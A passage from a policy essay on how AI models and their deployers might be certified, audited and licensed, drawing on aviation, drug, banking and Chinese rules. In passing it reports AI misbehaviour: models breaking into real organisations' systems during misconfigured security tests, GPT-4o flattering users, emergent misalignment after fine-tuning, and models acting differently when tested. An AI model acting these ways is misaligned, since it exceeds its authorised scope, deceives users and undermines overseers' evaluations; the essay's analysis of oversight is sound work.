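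The Tempe crash supports Smith's argument. Uber was supervising its safety drivers poorly before anybody died, and an inspector could have found this without understanding the software. The Cruise case supports the argument less well. Cruise's dishonesty gave regulators good reason to distrust its other safety claims, but they discovered the dishonesty only after the crash, when Cruise had already passed every stage of California's permit process.

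Waymo is the hardest case for the argument. It publishes crash data, files recalls and halted freeway trips in states where nobody had ordered it to. A trustworthy company would do these things, yet Waymo's cars kept driving into construction zones. Such a company is more likely to admit a fault and try to fix it, but regulators still have to check whether the fix works. As a company's cars cover more miles, its record should also become a better guide to common kinds of crash than its character.

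Smith's proxy is most useful for new companies and rare dangers, where there is little record. In those cases, regulators need a way to measure a company's trustworthiness without relying on what it says about itself. California could start by having police send the DMV a copy of every noncompliance notice. If a company reported fewer notices than the police did, the DMV would have some evidence about its honesty before a serious crash.

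## What can a certificate prove about an AI model?

A regulator that doesn't want to rely on a company's honesty can have somebody test the product. If an AI model passes, that shows one version behaved acceptably under particular conditions. It gives little evidence about failures too rare to turn up in the tests or uses the testers left out. Aviation regulators run one of the world's strictest certification schemes, and they depend on much more than testing.

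### How regulators certify an airliner

Certification starts with a standard. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes detailed rules for the design of large passenger aircraft. Some are easy to test, such as the rules that a wing must bear one and a half times the highest load expected in service and that a full cabin of passengers must be able to get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. Other rules are too strict for any test to confirm. A failure that would bring the aircraft down must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets as about once in a billion hours of flight.

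An aircraft maker gathers evidence from laboratory tests, test flights and engineering analysis. FAA engineers review it, or the FAA delegates the review to qualified employees of the maker. If the evidence is good enough, the FAA issues a type certificate for the design. The maker also needs approval for its factory, to ensure that the aircraft built there match the design, and each finished aircraft gets its own airworthiness certificate.

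The maker needs further approval for any major change to the design. An outside firm that wants to alter the aircraft, for example to carry freight, needs a supplemental certificate. If a danger emerges in service, the FAA can order owners to inspect or repair their aircraft, and it can ground every aircraft of that type.

A type certificate doesn't allow anyone to carry passengers. An airline needs an operating certificate, which the FAA grants after examining the airline's maintenance, manuals, training and managers. The pilots need licences and a separate qualification for each type of large aircraft they fly. These approvals depend on one another, because aircraft designers make assumptions about how well pilots will cope when something breaks.

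The system as a whole has an excellent record. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airline killed more than one person. But two crashes of a new American-built airliner, both at foreign airlines, exposed serious weaknesses in how the FAA had certified it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a change to the 737, a design it had first certified in 1967, so Boeing did not need a completely new certificate. The MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines that made its nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high.

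In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way in March 2019, killing 157.

MCAS was originally designed to work only at high speed and needed two kinds of signal to activate. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail much further, and left it dependent on a single sensor. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing this change. Some FAA test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training said they did not.

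Boeing's own staff did much of the certifying. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated almost 90% of the certification plans for the MAX to the company. In an internal Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents who did this work said they had felt undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and that this deception kept MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. A jury later acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged.

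The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers for decades, including the years when American air travel became very safe, so delegation alone doesn't explain the MCAS failure. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and correct it within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how crews would react with several alarms going off at once. The aircraft's certificate therefore depended on an untested assumption about pilots, many of whom did not know that MCAS existed.

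The FAA was also slow to act on risks it knew about. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when most other countries already had, and didn't lift the order for 20 months.

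Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could act on its behalf and requiring companies to disclose more about safety-critical systems. Similar problems could arise in AI, where the developer knows far more about a model than an outside assessor. An update to the model could leave an assessor with outdated information, as the 2016 change to MCAS did.

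### How much a clean test record shows

A tester who runs a model through *n* conversations and finds no failures may have been lucky, so the model's failure rate could still be above zero. A simple calculation shows how high the rate could plausibly be.

Let *p* be the chance of failure in any one conversation. The chance that a conversation goes well is 1 − *p*. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time:

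(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret a perfect test record. If a model's true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure.

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million real conversations at that limit |
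|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, a tester needs about three million conversations without a failure. If one failure turns up, the number rises to about 4.7 million. Smaller tests can easily miss a dangerous fault. If a triage assistant fails to recognise an emergency once in every 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the fault.

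Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A self-driving car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Waymo's whole fleet had not driven that far by February 2026, and no single version of its software had come close, because the company had updated it many times.

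Running millions of AI conversations costs far less than driving millions of miles, but no team of doctors could read three million triage conversations. Testers would probably use another model to grade most of them. If that model detected only half the failures, the limit would double to about 6/*n*.

Testing can't verify that an aircraft meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would take about 270 years to accumulate that many hours. Engineers instead calculate how the failures of individual parts could combine. If each of two independent units fails once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. MCAS lacked this protection because it relied on one sensor.

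Engineers can't calculate a large AI model's failure rate from its parts, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that don't have separate functions or known failure rates. They can add independent safeguards around the model, such as a filter that sends any message mentioning chest pain to a nurse, but the failure rate they then calculate is for the whole system, not the model alone.

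### When real use differs from the tests

The rule of three assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. If people use the model in ways that the tests left out, a clean record says nothing about those uses. Suppose three million clean tests have put the limit at one failure in a million, but 1% of real conversations are of a kind the testers never tried, and the model fails in one in a thousand of those. The overall failure rate could then be:

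(0.99 × 1/1,000,000) + (0.01 × 1/1,000) ≈ 11 in a million

That is 11 times the limit, even though the testers did their sums correctly. More tests of the same kind would not help.

Medical chatbots can perform much better when tested alone than when people use them. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave three language models descriptions of ten medical situations. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. The researchers also asked 1,298 members of the public to work out what to do in the same situations, some of them with a model's help. Those with a chatbot identified a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Chatbot users often left out important details and sometimes overlooked a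 correct suggestion.

Those models are now badly out of date, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the test of medical knowledge did not measure what happened when people used the models, so a regulator certifying the triage assistant would want tests with patients.

Test cases may also not be independent. A thousand rewordings of one question about chest pain provide much less evidence than a thousand different cases. And some users search for failures on purpose. A flaw may turn up only once in ten million ordinary conversations, but that rarity offers little protection against someone who has found the wording that triggers it and can reuse it.

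Developers try to close the gap by simulating real use, but Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, accepts that simulated deployments never perfectly replicate real ones. Simulated tests can also reach real systems by mistake. In four cybersecurity tests, testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests wrongly, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the incidents. The company found the fourth while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator, then searched a broader set of 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An assessor who had relied on the first search would have had an incomplete record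 of what the models did.

### What model tests establish now

Tests can show that a model can do something, since one success is enough. Showing that it can't is much harder, because the result depends on the tools and computing time that testers give it. In July 2025 the AI company xAI reported that its Grok 4 model, working without tools, correctly answered about 25% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test. With tools such as web search, it answered about 39%. A version that ran several copies of the model in parallel on each question answered about 44%.

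A certificate that a model is too weak to help with some dangerous task would therefore need to specify the tools and computing budget it assumes. It could become misleading if a downstream developer connected the model to better tools, even without changing the model itself.

But developers change their models. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT. After another update in April 2025, the model began flattering users and endorsing bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company's standard tests had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases specifically measured excessive flattery, so a certificate based on those tests would have missed the problem too.

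Small changes to a model can also have unexpectedly broad effects. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The altered model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. Aviation handles this kind of risk with supplemental certificates, which require whoever alters an aircraft to show that it is still safe. For AI, an assessor would need to decide which changes require new tests, and requiring a full set for every minor update could delay security fixes.

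A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, a limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges.

That report, from August 2026, is one of the most detailed attempts by a developer to argue that its models are safe enough. In it, Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In October, the evaluation organisation METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought that Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were still limited. They were much less impressed by the evidence about its safeguards and training, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".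 They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A finding that a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe is a weak basis for a lasting certificate, since it may not hold for a more capable successor. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was also fairly limited. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have redacted their review or blocked its publication, though it did neither.

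METR had found similar weaknesses earlier in the year. In February Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. An official deciding whether to approve the model before release would not have had all of this evidence.

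The two organisations also differed over the standard. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had written that threshold itself and revised it since its previous report, whereas an aircraft maker can't rewrite the FAA's rule on wing strength.

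Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field isn't ready to verify safety claims of this kind. She points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful model might undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Developers may also have trained their models to do well on the benchmarks they report. She would rather have outside investigators produce and publish much more evidence, so that other scientists can judge it.

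Cotra's criticism applies mainly to loss of control, where there is no record of past catastrophes to learn from. Testers can answer narrower questions better, such as how often a model invents medical references or gives instructions for making a known poison. A certificate could reasonably cover such questions if it named the model version, tools and test conditions.

### The case for approval before release

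The best-known early proposal for approving AI in advance is Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), named after the US Food and Drug Administration. Tutt proposed an agency that would sort algorithms by how dangerous and hard to understand they were. It could require disclosure from some developers, restrict how people used certain algorithms, and keep the riskiest ones off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. Tutt doubted that lawsuits would be enough, because victims would struggle to trace an injury to an algorithm and a single flaw could harm many people before any court ruled on it.

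Others have since made similar proposals for the most advanced models. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define this kind of regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the next step. A law that only requires companies to report test results, or that bars them from the market for other reasons, does not meet this definition. The veto gives companies a reason to do more tests and to follow the regulator's methods. Drug companies also need approval for their future products, which usually earn more than their old ones, so they have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. AI developers would probably feel the same pressure because they release new models so often.

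The thalidomide case is a good argument for a veto. In 1960 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe. She found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, partly because she worried about nerve damage. While she waited, doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and the American company withdrew its application. Kelsey had kept the drug off the market because the company had not shown that it was safe, and the delay protected people from a harm that she had not predicted and nobody had tested for.

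An AI regulator with the same power could block a model without first proving it dangerous, which matters when the methods for measuring danger are poor. But the regulator would need to know roughly what evidence is enough to approve a model. Otherwise it might block everything or approve models on tests that prove very little.

Carpenter and Ezell are sceptical about copying drug approval directly, because it depends on conditions that general-purpose AI does not meet very well.

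| Condition | A new drug | A general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can identify the product | A molecule with a fixed structure | Parameters that may change, used with many different tools and instructions |
| Testers know which harms to look for | Well-studied dangers, such as liver damage | Some known harms, and others that nobody has learned to measure |
| The regulator can see the tests | Registered trials, usually in hospitals and clinics | Often private tests on the developer's computers |
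| Companies cannot easily hide development | Doctors, insurers and drug enforcement agencies watch the market | Anyone with suitable hardware can modify an open-weight model, whose parameters are public |

A drug trial also tests the product on patients with a particular disease, but the developer of a general model can't run a trial for every purpose. So drug-style approval is more convincing for the triage assistant, which has one medical purpose, than for the model inside it.

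### Scherer's alternative

Matthew Scherer proposed a less restrictive plan in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). An agency would certify AI systems, but companies could still sell uncertified ones. A person injured by a certified system would have to prove that a company involved had been negligent. If the system was uncertified, the companies would be strictly liable, meaning that they would have to pay even if they had been careful, and the victim could recover the whole sum from any one of them. Companies would also be strictly liable if they altered a certified system beyond what the agency had approved.

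A developer that expected its system to cause little harm could skip the agency and accept the liability, while one that feared large claims would have good reason to apply. The agency would not have to review every harmless program, and courts would still deal with negligence. But liability does little to deter a company that is too poor to pay for the harm it might cause. Some developers might also risk a lawsuit when the harm is unlikely to be traced to them.

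The plan also depends heavily on the quality of the certificate. If the agency's tests missed a rare fault and nobody had been negligent, the injured person would get nothing. The Victorian railway passenger who lost his case over a flawed carriage wheel was in much the same position.

American medical law already offers something like Scherer's bargain. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was treating a patient's blocked artery. The U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law prevented the patient from suing under state law over the design, because the device had passed the FDA's strictest review, which took the agency's staff about 1,200 hours on average. A year later the court refused similar protection to a drug maker whose FDA-approved label had not warned strongly enough about a way of injecting the drug. Congress had written the protection into a statute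 for devices but not for drugs, and the court thought lawsuits over drugs helped uncover dangers that the agency had missed.

California considered a similar exchange for AI. An early version of Senate Bill 813 would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits, according to Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. But under the enacted law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. A jury can consider what the auditor tested and what the auditor left out. This seems a better rule than a fixed reduction in liability, because present tests can establish little about rare failures.

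### Who should do the certifying?

A government agency is the obvious choice to certify AI models, but it may struggle to hire people who understand the newest ones. The FAA delegated so much certification work to Boeing partly because it lacked staff and specialist knowledge. Developers have the knowledge to certify their own models, but they also have a reason to approve them.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that private companies regulate AI. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Every AI company covered by the scheme would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete on cost and quality, and AI companies could switch between them. A regulator could lose its licence if its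 clients kept missing the government's targets.

Competition among regulators might produce better tests than a single agency would, but it might also reward leniency, which the government would have to notice before anything serious went wrong. For common accidents, the government could compare the records of each regulator's clients. But catastrophes should almost never happen, so a careless regulator and a careful one could have identical records for years. The plan is therefore more promising for everyday harms than for the dangers that most worry people about advanced AI.

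Good evidence on paid inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

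Auditing AI is harder than measuring smoke, because a second auditor can't always repeat the measurement and get a clear answer. The auditor's independence is probably more important as a result, since a client has more room to argue for a favourable judgement.

METR's arrangements with Anthropic became somewhat more independent during 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. For the November review, METR had much more access to private data. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the redactions mattered to its findings. But these protections came from an agreement between the two organisations, and a less willing developer could refuse them.

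California is trying to put the independence of AI auditors into law. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was setting its own auditing rules before national and international standards were ready.

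California's AB 1405 applies to anyone who audits whether a company's AI controls and procedures meet state law. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must set up a public register of auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would be likely to affect their judgement. People can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate an auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general. California has therefore created something close to an operator licence for auditors, though not for the companies they audit.

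SB 813 adds a higher status, called "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 1, 2028, the same agency must publish criteria for choosing these organisations and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must explain which benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The company under assessment can pay the organisation at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

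The agency will judge the auditors but won't set a pass mark for models. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum standards and more demanding safety standards, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law instead requires working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. This may be sensible while the science is unsettled, but it means that two approved organisations could examine the same model by different methods and reach different conclusions without breaking the rules.

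SB 813 doesn't require companies to have their AI audited before offering it in California, so a developer with a poor model can skip the audit. Developers that do get audited choose their own auditor, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee doesn't depend on what it finds. California could copy Gujarat by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund, but it would first have to make the audits compulsory.

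## What could a deployer's licence control?

A licence could cover how the triage clinic uses its AI assistant, including whether a nurse is free when the assistant flags an emergency. Testing the model can't show whether a nurse will be free. American bank supervisors and China's internet regulator already regulate AI partly at the point of use, so regulators have some experience to draw on.

### What the clinic would have to do

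| Licence condition | What an inspector could check at the clinic | What a model certificate could add |
|---|---|---|
| Competent staff | Training, nurse rotas, who may overrule the assistant | Nothing |
| Limits on use | Which patients get the assistant, and for what | A list of the uses that testers tried |
| Monitoring | Whether nurses notice wrong advice | A failure rate to compare with the clinic's own |
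| Incident reports | Whether staff record mistakes and pass them on | Nothing |
| Insurance | Whether the policy covers AI advice | Test results that help an insurer set a price |
| Suspension | Whether the clinic has broken its conditions | Grounds for withdrawing the model from everyone, not for stopping one careless clinic |

Staffing needs can be partly calculated. Suppose 400 patients a day use the assistant and it passes 5% of them to a nurse. Those 20 cases, at 15 minutes each, take five hours of a nurse's time, and neither the developer nor the software firm can promise those hours.

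The regulator could also require the clinic to test whether its nurses still read the assistant's recommendations. Airport security agencies similarly project images of weapons onto X-ray scans and record whether the screener notices. The clinic could add ten wrong recommendations a month, about invented patients, to its nurses' queue. If the nurses caught only six, the clinic would learn, before a real patient was hurt, that its human review was failing.

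Incident reports are most useful when many clinics send them to the same place. At 400 conversations a day, a fault that appears once in 10,000 would affect about 15 of the clinic's patients a year. If the clinic heard of one case in ten, it would learn of one or two, which could easily look like bad luck. Five hundred such clinics would report about 730 cases a year, and someone comparing them would probably spot the pattern. A licence could require every clinic to send its reports to the regulator and the software firm.

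Insurance would help ensure that an injured patient could be compensated, but the clinic might struggle to buy it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps. The percentage is so large partly because ChatGPT did not exist in 2021. Still, the clinic could be wrong to assume that its ordinary policy covered the assistant.

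Grounds for suspension might include hiding incidents, leaving the nurses' queue unattended, or installing a new version of the assistant without checking it. The regulator could limit the assistant to certain hours or patients without closing the clinic, much as California barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep driving elsewhere. The clinic would need a working phone line so that patients still had someone to ask during a suspension.

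### Approving one deployment at a time

A regulator could go further and approve each use of an AI system separately. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes this and defines a deployment by six things:

deployment = (model, data, permitted actions, human oversight, shutdown controls, intended use)

If the clinic let its assistant book ambulances as well as recommend them, it would have to justify a new deployment even if the model stayed the same, because the permitted actions would have changed.

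Under the proposal, assessors would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and professional norms, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. For risk, a higher score would have to mean lower risk. In safety-critical settings, every score must reach its pass mark. Suppose every pass mark is 70 and the clinic scores 90, 85, 88, 40 and 92, with the 40 given for human control because nobody can switch the assistant off. The clinic fails, even though its average is 79.

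The regulator could attach conditions to an approval, such as a human veto, and suspend or revoke the approval after a serious incident. The rule is clear, but it needs reliable scores, and nobody has a settled way to score an AI system's alignment out of 100. A hospital with 30 AI tools might also need 30 approvals, and assessing each tool separately could miss problems that affect the whole hospital, such as poor training.

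### How American bank supervisors deal with models

Bank supervisors have long dealt with organisations that rely on complicated models. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the current US guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), on April 17, replacing guidance from 2011. "Model" here means a quantitative method, such as one that estimates how many borrowers will fail to repay.

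Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, by examining its assumptions and comparing its estimates with actual outcomes. If the model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and 4% do, the bank should find out why and perhaps rebuild it. People with enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to force a change should challenge the model. The bank should keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. According to the guidance, even a sound model can be dangerous if a bank misuses it, and similar models can carry different risks at two banks.

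This approach has a mixed record. In 2012, a year after the earlier guidance appeared, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on complex trades. Despite a written procedure for challenging models, the bank's own reviewers had approved a new risk model that contained spreadsheet errors and roughly halved the risk the trading unit reported.

The 2026 guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions with some independence. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, confirms that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. But they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or broken laws, because they supervise the bank as an institution, whatever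 software it buys.

By June 2026, bank examiners were asking about newer AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received a set of questions and risk tiers from their umbrella group (Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026)). Federal agencies had left agentic AI out of their guidance, and that same month state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach (Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026)).

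The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework, issued in November, for examining banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The title comes from the US government's new term for AI and does not imply that the systems are smarter than people. The framework bases controls on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the technology is. The OCC (2026) notes that a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

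Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what examiners may look for. Before deployment, a bank might record what the system may and may not do, who can use it, which data it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. For riskier uses, the bank might rehearse stopping the system and working without it. The framework distinguishes between a person who approves each action beforehand and one who watches and can step in. In the clinic, a nurse who reads every recommendation before the patient sees it is approving actions, while a manager who watches a dashboard is monitoring them.

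Most of this would carry over to a clinic's licence. But the OCC framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks, and it is too new to have any results. A health regulator that copied it would have to change "may" to "must" for the conditions it considered essential.

### China's filing system

China comes closer to requiring permission for AI services. Under rules from 2023, companies must file certain generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering them to the public. In practice, the regulator can hold up a service that does not satisfy it. The requirement covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). A company that uses AI only internally does not have to file.

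An app that connects directly to a model already on file goes through a simpler registration with a local office and must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. By October 31, 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or features, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025.

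Before filing, companies test the service against a technical standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, which has since become a national standard. The 2024 version requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Reviewers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the service's answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Reviewers also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, of which 96% must pass.

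The first category of forbidden content is anything contrary to "core socialist values", including material that the government considers a threat to its power. Other categories cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. HRIC (2026), a human rights group that focuses on China, objects that the government is building political requirements into the design of AI systems. A filing number is therefore partly evidence of censorship. A service could also pass while giving unacceptable answers to up to one test question in ten, which is far too loose a standard for a triage assistant's advice on chest pain.

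China's system shows that a government can process large numbers of services. In Beijing, the average filing took about two months by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Permission can also depend on the device. In November, Apple completed a filing that extended its AI service to tablets and laptops, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026).

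Enforcement also takes a lot of work. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, Chinese regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *Artificial Intelligence Monthly* (2026). That is several times the number of services and apps on the registers, although some of the products may have been properly filed and broken other rules. None of these figures shows whether harm to users fell.

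### Licensing the AI as if it were a doctor

In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra proposed licensing the AI itself, much as American states license doctors and nurse practitioners. The clinic would not hold the licence, but it would still have an important part in deciding how to use the AI.

Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania where Bressman is a fellow, summarises the stages. The AI would first pass the equivalent of a medical board examination. It would then complete a "residency", a supervised trial at a health system with AI expertise. A licence would state which tasks the AI could do, for which patients, and with how much independence. Each hospital would decide which of those tasks to allow, and could switch the AI off if its results were poor. The AI would take updated tests every year, and a board could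 put it on probation, order changes or revoke its licence.

Bressman and colleagues would prefer a federal board to oversee the licensing system. The FDA could remain responsible for testing before release, so developers would not need approval from 50 states. State medical boards could handle discipline.

The proposal improves on a one-off certificate because it adds a supervised trial and continuing checks. But the comparison with doctors fails on discipline. The threat of losing a licence deters doctors because they have careers to protect, but it can't deter software, so any deterrent has to work through the company that makes it. Suspending a widely used AI system could also disrupt thousands of clinics at once, rather than the single practice affected when a doctor is suspended, so a board might be reluctant to act.

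Examinations are also a weaker test of AI than of people. An examiner can assume that a doctor who passes also has abilities the exam didn't cover, such as noticing that a patient is confused, but an AI system may pass without them. Annual retesting could also easily miss a bad update, since one can be released and withdrawn within days, as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o was.

The proposal divides liability according to how independently the AI works. If the AI works under supervision or does riskier tasks, the clinician and the hospital could be liable. If it handles lower-risk tasks more independently, the developer becomes liable. This gives developers a reason to be cautious about claiming that their products need no supervision. The division is less fair to a nurse who must answer for a recommendation but cannot find out how the AI reached it.

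Utah is testing a limited form of independent practice. In January 2026 it announced an agreement with the company Doctronic that lets an AI system renew certain prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. The trial excludes some riskier drugs, including those for pain and attention disorders. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system can renew prescriptions in that class on its own.

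By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a mistake would only show that the error rate was probably below 1.2%, so Utah would need to keep monitoring the results after the doctors step back. Utah's permission is based on an agreement with a company, so it is closer to an operator licence with conditions than to a medical licence for software.

### The case for regulating use

The strongest reason to regulate use is that an invented fact does far more harm in a triage conversation than in a draft email. Regulating use lets health officials decide what a clinic needs without also writing rules for email. Supporters also argue that it leaves developers free to experiment without asking permission first. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note this argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, but they reject use-based rules as the main response to the most advanced AI.

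Americans who want to regulate use also have a constitutional argument. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require a permit to publish something. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew that decision to reconsider the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could rule again. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

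A permit for publishing a model's weights, or parameters, could face the same challenge. But nobody can learn much by reading billions of weights, whereas programmers can read source code. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that code is speech but allowed the restriction because of what the program did. A court could treat weights similarly, particularly if the government had good evidence of danger. The challenge is serious but far from certain to succeed.

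This argument is weaker against a licence for the clinic, because states have licensed medical practice for more than a century. It is also weak against rules for a company that keeps its weights private and sells access to the model, since that company isn't trying to publish them.

### What a deployer cannot inspect

The clinic can watch the assistant's advice, but it can't look inside the model to find out why the advice was wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is a basic weakness of regulating use. A dangerous tendency, such as deceiving people, may enter the model during training, and users will generally struggle to detect it. It makes little sense to give users the duty of preventing an AI system from blackmailing or defrauding them.

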